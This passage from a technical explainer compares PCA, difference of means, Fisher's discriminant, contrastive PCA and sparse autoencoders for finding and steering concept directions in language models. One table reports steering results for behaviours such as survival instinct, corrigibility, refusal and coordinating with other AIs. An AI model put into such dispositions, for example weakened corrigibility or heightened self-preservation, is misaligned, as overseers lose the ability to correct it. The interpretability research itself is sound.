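Using both pairing and averaging does not guarantee a meaningful PC1. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied six contrasts in how a prompt describes the model's situation, including whether someone will score the answer, whether errors have consequences and whether the audience is expert. For each contrast, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts, with the same question but a different introduction within each pair, and computed the difference between the two mean activations. They then applied PCA to the six difference vectors.

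PC1 explained between 68% and 97% of the variance, depending on the model. Li and colleagues conclude that the mean differences mostly reflect a shared signal that the prompt has been modified. But the weight vectors of classifiers trained separately for each contrast were nearly perpendicular, with no cosine above 0.25 in absolute value.

The evidence doesn't strongly support the conclusion that PC1 tracks whether a prompt was modified, though the concern is plausible. Both prompts in a pair have an added introduction. For example, one might begin with a notice that the answer will be scored, and the other with a note that a friend is asking casually. The subtraction would therefore largely cancel a signal that responded only to the presence of an introduction.

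In each of the four models with a full list of components, the sixth component explains 0.0% of the variance. Centring would produce this result, because six centred vectors span at most five dimensions. If Li and colleagues did centre the vectors before PCA, they removed any signal that contributed equally to all six. PC1 could then reflect a shared signal only if the signal's strength differed between the contrasts.

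PC1 can dominate even when the mean differences share no signal. Suppose the six mean differences are perpendicular to each other, five with length 1 and the sixth with length 5. After centring, PC1 explains 84% of the variance and points almost entirely along the longest vector. This could easily happen here, because some contrasts change the task much more than others. One pair of introductions contrasts a request for an immediate final answer with a request for a full chain of reasoning, which probably affects the activation before the answer more than a remark about who is asking.

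The nearly perpendicular classifier weights don't help distinguish these explanations, because unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular anyway. The lengths of the six mean differences and the cosines between them would be more informative. Rescaling the six vectors to equal length before PCA, as the gender study did with its word pairs, would also keep one large contrast from determining PC1.

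## Methods that use labels or comparison data

A researcher who knows which examples have a concept, or has a second dataset in which the concept doesn't vary, can look for the concept's direction without relying on how much the activations vary along it. Difference of means, Fisher's discriminant, contrastive PCA and demixed PCA all use such information. In published steering experiments, difference of means usually does better than a single principal component, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how the researchers ran PCA.

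### Three methods on one example

Take the earlier example of two balanced classes with |δ| = 4, a background variance of 1 and a nuisance of variance 8 at 45° to δ. If δ = (4, 0), the within-class and total covariances are, with rows separated by semicolons,

Σ_W = (5, 4; 4, 5) and Σ = (9, 4; 4, 5).

As before, PC1 tilts 31.7° from δ towards the nuisance.

Difference of means maximises (vᵀδ)², so it returns δ. The nuisance has the same average in both classes, so subtracting the means removes it. The nuisance still affects individual scores, since the within-class variance along δ is 5.

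Fisher's discriminant, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, takes this spread into account. It maximises the squared difference between the class means relative to the variance within classes,

(vᵀδ)² / vᵀΣ_W v.

The solution is proportional to Σ_W⁻¹δ. In the example, this vector is (5, −4), which lies 38.7° from δ on the side away from the nuisance.

Contrastive PCA, which Abubakar Abid and colleagues introduced in 2018, needs a background dataset instead of labels. It maximises

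vᵀ(Σ − αΣ₀)v,

where Σ₀ is the covariance of the background data and the researcher chooses the weight α. Suppose the background texts all lack the concept but have the same nuisance and noise, so that Σ₀ = Σ_W. The angle θ between the leading direction and δ then satisfies tan 2θ = 2(1 − α), with positive angles towards the nuisance.

| Method | Angle from δ | Alignment with δ | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
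| PCA | 31.7° | 0.72 | 28% |
| Difference of means | 0° | 1.00 | 19% |
| Contrastive PCA, α = 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 19% |
| Contrastive PCA, α = 2 | −31.7° | 0.72 | 8% |
| Fisher's discriminant | −38.7° | 0.61 | 7% |

The error rates assume normally distributed classes and a threshold halfway between their means.

With α = 0, contrastive PCA is ordinary PCA. As α grows, the leading eigenvalue falls, reaching zero at α = 3.22, where the leading direction is Fisher's. Whenever Σ₀ = Σ_W, the leading direction is Fisher's when the leading eigenvalue is zero, because α then equals the largest possible ratio of vᵀΣv to vᵀΣ_W v, which Fisher's direction attains. For very large α, the method returns the direction with the least background variance, even if the classes don't differ along it.

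Contrastive PCA improves on PCA if the background data shares the main nuisances and the concept doesn't vary in it. A background without the nuisance would not change PC1. If the nuisance were twice as strong in the background as in the target data, α = 1 would overshoot by 31.7°. The right α is hard to identify without labels.

### Reading a concept and writing it

Fisher's direction classifies best in the example, although its alignment with δ is lower than PC1's. The second coordinate contains the nuisance but no difference between the class means, so giving it a negative weight cancels part of the nuisance in the first coordinate. This helps classification but not steering, because moving an activation along Fisher's direction by 4 in the first coordinate also moves it by −3.2 in the second, where the class means are the same.

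Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* that the two directions coincide when the within-class variance is equal in every direction. The directions also stay close if the ratio c of the largest to the smallest within-class eigenvalue is bounded. By a standard inequality, their alignment is at least 4c/(1 + c)². This lower bound is 0.36 for c = 9, as in the example, but only 0.04 for c = 100, so the two directions could be far apart in activations.

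Fisher's discriminant also needs an inverse of Σ_W, which doesn't exist when there are fewer examples than dimensions. The usual fix is to add a constant κ to every diagonal entry of Σ_W. A larger κ moves the resulting direction towards δ. In the example, κ = 5 gives the direction (10, −4), which has an alignment of 0.86 and an error rate of 11%.

Neuroscientists use demixed PCA for recordings in which several labelled factors vary at once, such as the stimulus and the animal's decision. For text, the factors could be truth and topic, with examples of every combination. The method uses one set of directions to read a factor from the activations and another to reconstruct the part of the activations that depends on that factor.

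1. For each value of one factor, average the activations over all values of the others. This gives the part of each activation that depends on that factor alone.
2. Find a few directions to read from the full activation, and as many to write back, so that the result is as close as possible to that part in squared error.
3. Repeat for the other factors and for their interactions.

With a single binary label, demixed PCA's writing direction is the difference of means, δ. Its reading direction is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, which has the same direction as Fisher's discriminant, Σ_W⁻¹δ.

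This method's advantage over PCA is greatest when two concepts have equal variance or directions that are not at right angles, since PCA then mixes them. If every combination of concepts is equally common, averaging over one concept removes its effect from the part assigned to the other, and the writing directions match the concepts' directions even if those are 60° apart. However, covering every combination becomes difficult as the number of concepts grows, since ten binary concepts have 1,024 combinations.

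### When PCA can still do better

Labelling data takes work, and PCA can use a much larger dataset because it needs no labels. For example, with d = 4,096, |δ| = 4σ and no nuisance, the difference of means from 100 labelled examples has an alignment of only 0.09 with the true direction, while PC1 of 20,000 unlabelled examples reaches 0.94. PCA loses this advantage if a nuisance has more variance than the concept.

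If a random 10% of the labels are wrong in balanced classes, the estimated difference shrinks by 20% but still points along δ on average. Systematic differences between the two groups, other than the concept itself, do more harm than random label errors, as they do with paired prompts.

### Seven behaviours in a chat model

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared ways of computing a steering vector from pairs of prompts. Each pair had the same multiple-choice question but ended with a different answer letter, one for the target behaviour and one for its opposite. Let h⁺ and h⁻ be the two activations. Im and Li prove that the vector v that minimises

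E|h⁺ − h⁻ − v|²

is the mean of the differences, h⁺ − h⁻. The gradient with respect to v is 2v − 2E[h⁺ − h⁻], which is zero only at the mean.

The theorem correctly shows that adding the difference of means minimises the average squared distance between activations and their partners. It does not show that this shift has the best effect on behaviour, because squared error weights all directions equally, while a network may be much more sensitive to some than to others.

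Im and Li steered Llama-7B-Chat at layer 13 and measured how often it chose the target answer on held-out questions. They used separate validation questions to set each vector's multiplier between 0.5 and 3.

| Behaviour | Difference of means | PC1 of differences | PC1 of activations | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 74% | 48% | 48% | 52% |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 90% | 68% | 62% | 82% |
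| One-boxing in Newcomb's problem | 64% | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| Refusal | 90% | 64% | 66% | 80% |
| Self-awareness | 80% | 32% | 32% | 36% |
| Survival instinct | 64% | 58% | 58% | 44% |
| Wealth-seeking | 62% | 56% | 56% | 54% |

Difference of means performed best on all seven behaviours, averaging 75%, compared with 53% for each PCA variant. It also performed best when the vectors were subtracted to suppress the behaviours.

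Two choices probably put PCA at a disadvantage. Im and Li describe PC1 as undefined when all the differences are identical, which is true only if PCA centres them. Centring removes the shared effect of the concept. The PCA vectors also had length 1 before multiplication, while the difference of means kept its original length. For refusal, the average probability of the target answer was 64.5% when PC1 of the differences was added and 63.0% when it was subtracted. The effect could be this small because the vector points the wrong way or because it is too short.

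For corrigibility, at least, PC1 of the differences was the wrong direction. Im and Li plotted the activations and found that the two classes were separated along a line nearly perpendicular to it.

On survival-instinct questions where the model already preferred the target answer, adding the difference of means lowered the probability of that answer by 53 percentage points, while adding PC1 of the differences raised it by 6. The large average gains from the difference of means therefore came from questions the model had previously answered the other way.

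The results for free-form answers are less clear. When GPT-4 judged them, the gap in scores between adding and subtracting the vector was largest for difference of means on four behaviours and for the classifier on three. When Im and Li only added the vectors, PC1 of the differences scored higher than difference of means on survival instinct and wealth-seeking, but by at most 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

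### Five hundred concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) avoids the vector-length problem because it uses directions of length 1 and tunes the strength for each concept. It covers 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that mention it, and another 72 responses served as negative examples.

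Wu and colleagues tested how well each direction detects a concept and how well it steers output toward that concept. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on each of three qualities: expression of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

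| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| PC1 of random differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PC1 of positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The classifier detected concepts as well as difference of means did, but steered slightly worse than PC1. This may be because a direction that detects a concept well can still steer poorly, though differences in training could also contribute. All of these methods steered much worse than prompting, which scored 0.894.

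The PCA baseline used only responses with the concept, centred on their own mean. Such data have no between-class variance, so PC1 can capture the concept only if its strength varies from token to token. But using all the responses made no significant difference, which suggests that nuisance variation dominated in both cases. If the data included massive activations, these could explain much of the result.

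The method based on random differences is a version of Zou and colleagues' reading vectors. It pairs tokens without regard to the concept, so it lacks the main advantage of matched prompts. Rescaling each difference to length 1 limits the influence of extreme activations, which may be why the method did somewhat better than plain PCA.

### Adding differences or squaring them

Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, propose a method close to the difference of means. It rescales each paired difference to length 1, giving vectors x₁, …, x_k, and adds them up. They justify the sum with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on the surface of a sphere. Its density is proportional to exp(c μᵀx), where μ is the mean direction and c measures how concentrated the distribution is. The most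 likely μ therefore maximises

μᵀx₁ + … + μᵀx_k,

and points along the sum of the vectors. PCA without centring instead maximises

(μᵀx₁)² + … + (μᵀx_k)².

A nuisance that changes sign from pair to pair therefore cancels in the sum but not in the squares. PCA has the advantage only if the researcher doesn't know which member of a pair has the concept.

On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the sum raised the average accuracy of three LLaMA-2 chat models from 60.7% with PCA to 62.3%. Both methods used six example questions. On four other question sets, the average gains over PCA ranged from 0.3 to 5.0 percentage points. The PCA figures come from earlier work by Zou and colleagues. Nguyen and Leng reran that analysis and left out two model-dataset combinations whose published figures they could not reproduce.

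They also steered LLaMA-2-7B from "king" towards "queen" and towards the capitalised "King". The sum moved the probabilities as intended, while PC1 moved them the opposite way. Reversing PC1's arbitrary sign might have fixed both cases, but it wouldn't fix a third, where the direction from French to Spanish unexpectedly made the capitalised word more likely.

### Filtering the difference of means

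Difference of means fails when the labelled groups differ in something besides the concept. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, address this with a version of contrastive PCA that uses many labelled concepts. For a target concept t, they start from δ_t, the target's mean activation minus the average of all the class means. Let S_c be the average of xxᵀ over the activations of class c, measured from the same centre. They compute the k leading eigenvectors of

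S_t − r × (the average of S_c over the other classes)

and project δ_t onto their span. This favours directions along which the target's activations lie far from the centre and those of the other classes lie close to it. The weight r plays the part of α.

To test the filter on data with a known nuisance variable, Xenos and colleagues grouped the instructions for ten AxBench concepts into five topics and drew about 90% of the examples from a single topic. The cosine between δ_t and the topic direction reached 0.849, so topic accounted for 72% of the vector's squared length. After projection, the cosine was 0.071. The unfiltered vector's steering score fell from 0.565 with balanced topics to 0.306 with skewed ones. The filtered vector scored 0.543 on the skewed data, close to the 0.583 from removing the known topic direction directly.

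The filter can identify a nuisance only if the other classes also vary along it. If only the target's texts had bullet points, the filter could not distinguish that formatting from part of the concept.

In the main experiment, the filtered vector beat every other steering method on all four benchmarks in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Xenos and colleagues tuned k and r for each concept, which gave the method more freedom than difference of means. With k = 32 and r = 1 throughout, the filtered vector still beat the other steering methods in ten of the twelve settings. Prompting did better than the filtered vector on AxBench. In a study with 23 human raters, the five methods included ranked in the same order as under the automated judge.

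The ordinary PCA baseline also beat difference of means in most settings, which seems to conflict with Im and Li. Some of the scores were:

| Benchmark and model | Difference of means | PC1 | PCA, up to 32 components | Filtered vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.1 |
| Personality, Qwen3-8B | 77.2 | 71.8 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| Personality, Gemma-2-9B | 77.2 | 75.8 | 72.7 | 82.4 |
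| Emotion, Qwen3-8B | 61.9 | 60.7 | 63.1 | 80.1 |
| Emotion, Gemma-2-9B | 78.9 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 89.4 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemma-2-9B | 84.8 | 79.9 | 85.7 | 92.2 |
| AxBench (0 to 2), Gemma-2-9B | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.84 |

Differences between the baselines explain most of the conflict. The stronger baseline uses up to 32 principal components of the target class's own activations, with the number tuned for each concept, whereas Im and Li used one component. A span of 32 directions can contain much of δ even if no single component is close to it. If the stronger baseline combines the components by projecting a difference of means onto their span, as the new method does, it is also a filtered difference of means and depends on labels.

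The one-component baseline did worse than difference of means in every row, which is consistent with Im and Li's result. But the gap was at most 6.4 points, compared with an average of about 21 in Im and Li's experiment. Xenos and colleagues computed this PC1 without removing the mean difference and set the steering strength relative to the length of each activation. This suggests that centring and vector length caused much of the gap in the earlier study, although the models and tasks also differ.

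The comparison also depends on how steering strength is tuned. On the emotion benchmark, difference of means did better than the 32-component baseline when each method used one strength for all emotions. The best strength for PCA varied more between emotions, so PCA gained more from tuning each emotion separately. In a test on 20-turn conversations, 36% of the early replies steered with difference of means were fluent and expressed the concept, compared with 9% for PCA.

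### Removing the leading components of neutral text

A simpler filter needs no other concepts. The researcher records activations on neutral text, in which the concept is absent, and computes the leading components. If these are the columns of N, the filtered concept vector is

δ − NNᵀδ.

These components are meant to represent differences in topic, format or position that occur in any text. Taking them from neutral text is safer than from the labelled data, where PC1 may be close to the concept. In the two-dimensional example, removing the labelled data's PC1 would delete 72% of δ's squared length.

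The filter recovers the concept direction exactly if that direction is at right angles to the nuisance and the two groups of prompts happened to differ in both. If the concept direction itself overlaps with the nuisance, the filter removes part of the concept. In the example, the neutral text's PC1 is the nuisance direction, and removing it turns (4, 0) into (2, −2). This reduces the classification error from 19% to 8% but lowers the alignment with δ to 0.5. Contrastive PCA also returns the direction of (2, −2) when α is very large.

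We can distinguish these two cases by checking whether the overlap persists on new prompts in which the nuisance is balanced, but not from the estimated vector alone.

It is better to exclude massive activations before choosing how many components to remove. A natural rule is to remove enough components to cover, for example, half of the variance in the neutral text. If massive activations put more than 90% of the variance in PC1, this rule removes only PC1 and leaves in the variation due to topic and format.

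### PCA before a supervised probe

Researchers also use PCA to reduce the number of dimensions in activations before training a probe, a classifier that predicts a label from the activations. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) use PCA for this reason in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They train probes to distinguish words that express a concept, such as a spatial relation, from other words in the same sentences. They project the activations onto half as many components as there are concept words, then train the probe on the component scores and convert its weights back into a direction in the original space.

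Adding dimensions makes a probe less accurate if they contain no signal. Suppose Fisher's discriminant uses k components and n examples from two balanced, normally distributed classes. Let D be the distance between the class means within those components, in within-class standard deviations. For large k and n, the error rate is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than

D²√(1 − k/n) / (2√(D² + 4k/n))

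standard deviations out on one side. The factor √(1 − k/n) comes from estimating Σ_W, and the term 4k/n from estimating the class means. The following table compares 20 components with 100, where D is 3 in all 100 components but may be smaller in the first 20:

| D in the first 20 components | Examples | Error with 20 | Error with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 8% | 17% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 7% | 8% |
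| 2 | 200 | 18% | 17% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 16% | 8% |
| 0 | 200 | 50% | 17% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 50% | 8% |

PCA halves the error in the first row, where examples are few and the leading components contain all of the signal. With 1,000 examples, PCA can reduce the error only slightly but can increase it a lot. In the last two rows, PCA has removed the concept, so someone relying on the probe would wrongly conclude that it is absent from the activations. This could easily happen with a feature like the hard one in Lampinen and colleagues' networks.

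It is therefore better to choose the number of components by the probe's accuracy on held-out examples than by explained variance, and to include the full activation among the options. Penalizing the squared size of the probe's weights is a gentler alternative. This also reduces the probe's use of low-variance components the most, but the probe can still use them if they carry a strong enough signal.

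## PCA compared with sparse dictionaries

Labels only help with concepts that a researcher already has in mind. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), like PCA, need no labels, but they can return more directions than the activation has dimensions. This is useful if networks use superposition, which means representing more concepts than there are dimensions, along directions that are not perpendicular, with only a few concepts active at once. PCA returns only perpendicular directions, at most one per dimension, so it can't recover such concepts individually even with unlimited data.

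### Three concepts in a plane

Suppose d = 2 and three independent concepts have directions h₁, h₂ and h₃, each of length 1 and at 120° to the other two. If each concept has variance s, the covariance matrix is

s(h₁h₁ᵀ + h₂h₂ᵀ + h₃h₃ᵀ) = 1.5s I.

The variance is the same in every direction, so PCA returns an arbitrary pair of perpendicular axes. If the concept along h₁ instead varies more than the other two, PC1 points along h₁. PC2 must then be perpendicular to h₁, so it contrasts the other two concepts. PCA can therefore match at most one of the three directions.

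Sparsity makes all three concepts recoverable. Suppose each concept is present in 5% of the examples, with a strength that varies. About 86% of the activations then contain no concept, and 95% of the rest contain exactly one. Nearly all the non-zero points therefore lie on three rays from the origin, which are easy to see on a plot. The covariance matrix does not reveal these rays. If each concept were present in half of the examples, only 43% of the non-zero points would lie on a ray.

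Knowing the directions is still not enough to determine the strengths. Because h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = 0, adding the same number to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged. The activation 2h₁ could come from strengths of (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) or (5, 3, 3), and the assumption of sparsity is the only reason to prefer (2, 0, 0).

Superposition is easier in high dimensions because many directions can be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B have a typical cosine of 0.02. If 64 other concepts are active with strength 1, together they typically add about 0.16 of interference to a projection onto one concept's direction. With 10,000 active concepts, the interference would be about 2, twice the concept's own signal.

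### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder, which Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, write as

f = σ(W_e x + b_e) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

The encoder turns the activation x into m numbers, usually with m larger than d, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each number by a direction, a column of W_d, and adds up the results to rebuild x. Researchers call these directions features and the whole set a dictionary. Training minimises

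|x − x̂|² + λS(f),

where S(f) is a penalty on using many features and λ sets its weight. In a ReLU SAE, σ replaces negative numbers with zero and S(f) is the sum of the values in f. A TopK SAE instead keeps the k largest values and needs no penalty.

In the example with three concepts, an encoder could project x onto each direction. For 2h₁ the projections are 2, −1 and −1, and replacing the negative ones with zero gives the correct strengths. For h₁ + h₂ the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the encoder finds the right concepts at half their true strength. No other three rows of encoder weights would get every pair right, because the three directions sum to zero. Sarawatula and Klindt cite earlier work that found SAEs don't fully solve this kind of problem and that deeper encoders may help.

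PCA describes every activation with the same k directions, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can use a different set for each activation. However, SAE training starts from random weights, so unlike PCA, it can produce different features when run twice on the same data.

### Early evidence from image networks

The idea of using more than variance to find directions is older than SAEs for language models. In 2012, Bengio and colleagues noted that the general form of ICA resembles sparse coding, the method SAEs developed from.

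*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) compared PCA and ICA on two early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. An earlier study of individual neurons had suggested seven properties that these layers should encode, such as the angle of a striped pattern or the contrast between green and purple. With 16 components, ICA found all seven in both layers. PCA missed the contrast between green and red in both layers and the stripe spacing in one. This is modest evidence, since the researchers compiled the list themselves and had no quantitative test for a match.

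### Reconstruction with 64 numbers

Delisle and Tan compared how well PCA and TopK SAEs reconstruct language model activations. The SAE dictionaries had four times as many features as the activations had dimensions, with at most 64 features active per token. They measured the error outside the first principal component (PC1) because massive activations would otherwise dominate the result.

They used two versions of PCA. Fixed PCA keeps the 64 components after PC1. Adaptive PCA chooses the 64 components with the largest squared scores separately for each token, which gives it some of an SAE's flexibility. The share of variance outside PC1 that each method left unexplained was:

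| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 34% | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 59% | 25% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 74% | 64% | 28% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59% | 47% | 32% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing components per token reduces the error by 10 percentage points, and replacing the components with learned directions reduces it by another 34. The SAE's advantage therefore comes mostly from its learned directions. The comparison slightly favours PCA, because the SAE has to reconstruct PC1 with the same 64 features.

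But the three descriptions differ in length, even though each uses 64 numbers. The SAE's description must also specify which 64 of the 16,384 features are active, which takes about 9 bits per active feature. Adaptive PCA needs about 7 bits to identify each component, and fixed PCA needs none. Better reconstruction is what we would expect if the activations were sums of a few directions from a large set, but it doesn't establish that the features are concepts.

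The remaining error is substantial, and the usual explained variance can hide it. If PC1 holds a share w₁ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, the error as a share of the variance outside PC1 is larger than the reported error by a factor of

1/(1 − w₁).

On held-out text, the SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B left about 0.04% of the total variance unexplained, but 33% of the variance outside PC1, a fraction about 890 times as large. This ratio was much smaller for many published dictionaries, and only 1.03 for OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, which rescale each activation to a standard length.

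### Detecting concepts with a few features

Delisle and Tan also tested concept detection on the sentiment, news topic and emotion tasks where PC1 alone did barely better than guessing. They used sparse probing, which selects SAE features using the training labels and trains a classifier on them. Across eight models, average accuracy was 56% to 63% with one feature and 74% to 81% with 20. The selection mattered a lot, since 20 randomly chosen features gave only 46% to 48%.

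PC1's poor result on these tasks isn't a fair test of PCA, because nobody selected the best component for each task. The full activations scored 79% to 86%, and in every model they scored higher than a set of 20 SAE features. A researcher who has labels and only wants to detect a known concept therefore has little reason to train an SAE first.

### Removing PC1 before training

PC1 also affects which SAE features seem important. Delisle and Tan measured a feature's importance by setting it to zero in the reconstruction and recording how much worse the model's predictions became. They counted features from different training runs as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

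Two runs of a TopK SAE can choose features that have little in common, because the SAE can rebuild a single direction v in many ways. To rebuild 10v, it could use one feature along v with a strength of 10, or two features at 60° to v, on opposite sides, each with a strength of 10. The two features' parts along v add up to 10v, and their perpendicular parts cancel. The pair can tilt away from v in any perpendicular direction, so many different pairs give the same result.

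Such features seem important because of the cancellation. Deleting one of the pair leaves 5v plus an error of length 8.7 in a direction where the activation had no component. This error can be enormous because PC1 scores can be enormous. In four of the models, removing only the perpendicular part of each of the top 50 features, one feature at a time, caused 88% to 100% of the average damage caused by removing the whole feature.

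Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract PC1 from the activations, train the SAE on the rest, and add PC1 back to its output. The percentages of shared features before and after this change were:

| Model | Top 50, before | Top 50, after | All features, before | All features, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 73.0 | 46.6 | 44.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0 | 92.0 | 62.9 | 58.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0 | 95.5 | 62.4 | 61.1 |
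| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 94.5 | 66.2 | 68.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0 | 99.5 | 47.8 | 61.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0 | 94.5 | 58.1 | 60.6 |

Across the affected models, agreement on the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The Gemma models, where PC1 holds less of the variance, had little room to improve. Agreement over the whole dictionary stayed moderate, so the change mostly fixes the ranking and doesn't remove the general instability of SAEs.

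Two more experiments support the explanation. In GPT-2, penalising the sum of the feature strengths raised agreement on the top 50 from 6% to 95% and changed sparsity and error by less than 1%. This penalty favours a single feature along v, because the pair in the example needs a total strength of 20. In Pythia-160M, removing PC1 raised agreement from 4% to 86%, and removing 2 to 50 components raised it to 74–90%. With only two runs, the differences within that range may be noise, but there is no sign that removing more components helps.

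The new top features are also more useful in some models. Delisle and Tan edited five features at a time to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. In Pythia-1.4B, the success rate rose from 0% to 37.5%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it reached only 2%. Written descriptions of the top features also predicted when they fire more accurately in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, but less accurately in Llama-3.1-8B. Many of Llama's PC1 features fire almost only at the start of a text, which may make them easy to describe.

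### Whitening before training

Sarawatula and Klindt use all the principal components to whiten the activations, then train the SAE on the result. They undo the whitening before measuring the reconstruction error, so the SAE is still trained to reconstruct the original activations.

They tested this on one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with several dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity. The average scores were:

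| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing with one feature | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Affecting one class selectively | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening raised sparse probing accuracy by about 7% for both ReLU and TopK SAEs and lowered explained variance by about 5%. Two other measures test whether deleting a few features removes one concept without disturbing others. Whitening improved these significantly only for ReLU SAEs, and whitened ReLU SAEs still scored below unwhitened TopK SAEs. The paper's headline gain of 372% is a rise from 0.021 to 0.098.

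To explain the benefit, Sarawatula and Klindt simulated two sparse concepts in a plane and tried every pair of candidate directions. The pair that gave the sparsest scores matched the true pair only after whitening. This is the same effect as in ICA, where whitening makes the directions of independent concepts perpendicular. But whitening can't make them all perpendicular when there are more concepts than dimensions. The three concepts at 120° already have equal variance in every direction, so whitening would leave their angles unchanged.

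Some of the benefit of whitening might come from shrinking PC1. Delisle and Tan's results suggest that this explains the gain in reconstruction better than the gain in sparse probing. In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening reduced the error outside PC1 by 39%, and removing PC1 while keeping the same number of coefficients reduced it by 38%. In Gemma-2-2B, whitening slightly increased this error. Removing PC1 changed the average accuracy of classifiers with 20 features by less than one percentage point in every model, so the gain in sparse probing probably has another cause. This comparison is tentative because the two studies used different tasks.

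### A small dictionary for one contrast

An SAE can also divide a single difference of means into parts. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) paired each of a model's activations on medical questions with the most similar activation on general instructions, took the difference between them, and trained an SAE on these differences. They didn't centre the differences; centring would have removed the average effect.

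Their SAE has two possible advantages over PCA. Its directions need not be perpendicular, and it can add features but not subtract them, whereas a principal component can have one topic at its positive end and an unrelated topic at its negative end. Superposition is not the reason to prefer the SAE here, because it had only 16 features, with about four active at a time, in a space of several thousand dimensions.

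Hiramatsu and colleagues steered two chat models with each feature, asked a language model to describe the effect, and filtered out features that were irrelevant, redundant or poorly described. The remaining medical features included cell signalling, treatments and references to research. To measure consistency, they steered the answers to 128 instructions, had a language model name the main concept added to each answer, and computed the average similarity between those names. The features were more consistent than the difference of means in seven of eight combinations of model, layer and dataset. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average similarity on the medical data was 0.46 for the features and 0.18 for the difference of means.

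The filter favours consistent features, and Hiramatsu and colleagues did not apply it to the difference of means. Filtering randomly chosen individual differences in the same way accounted for part of the improvement, but the SAE features were still more consistent in most settings. The researchers also tried singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. On the medical data, it produced directions for cell signalling and disease, but also for climate change and neural networks.

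### Concepts that need a plane

A sparse dictionary is not always the better description. A network may represent cyclic concepts, such as the day of the week, on a circle. If seven equally common days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the variance is 0.5 in every direction in the circle's plane, so PCA finds the plane but its axes within the plane are arbitrary.

Uneven data can make the axes look meaningful. If each weekend day makes up 5% of the examples and each weekday 18%, the variances along PC1 and PC2 become 0.58 and 0.36. PC1 then contrasts Monday and Tuesday with Thursday and Friday. An analyst might conclude that the network distinguishes the start of the working week from its end, although only the frequencies of the days have changed.

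An SAE would have to cover the circle with several features. If there were many points around the circle and the SAE used eight evenly spaced features, with only one active at a time, it would leave about 5% of the variance unexplained. Two principal components would explain all the variance and keep the days together as one concept.

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found a loop of this kind for colour in models that take both images and text (*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*). They averaged the activations for each of 100 hues around the colour wheel and plotted the averages on the first three principal components. The hues formed a closed but uneven loop, with the greens bunched together.

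The loop seems to occupy more than two dimensions. On a flat, even circle, the similarity between two hues would keep falling until they were opposite each other. Savietto and colleagues found that similarity reached its minimum before that point and then rose. A simple curve with this property has coordinates proportional to cos h, sin h, cos 2h and sin 2h for hue h. If the first two coordinates hold 70% of the variance, similarity is lowest when the hues are 126° apart and rises again towards 180°. PCA then returns two components with 35% of the variance each and two with 15% each. All four belong to hue, so an analyst who named them separately would count one concept four times.

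### Colours combined with shapes

Savietto and colleagues also used PCA to clean up concept vectors for combinations such as "red square". With N colours and N shapes there are N² combinations. If the network represents a combination by adding a colour vector and a shape vector, then

v_ij = m + c_i + s_j,

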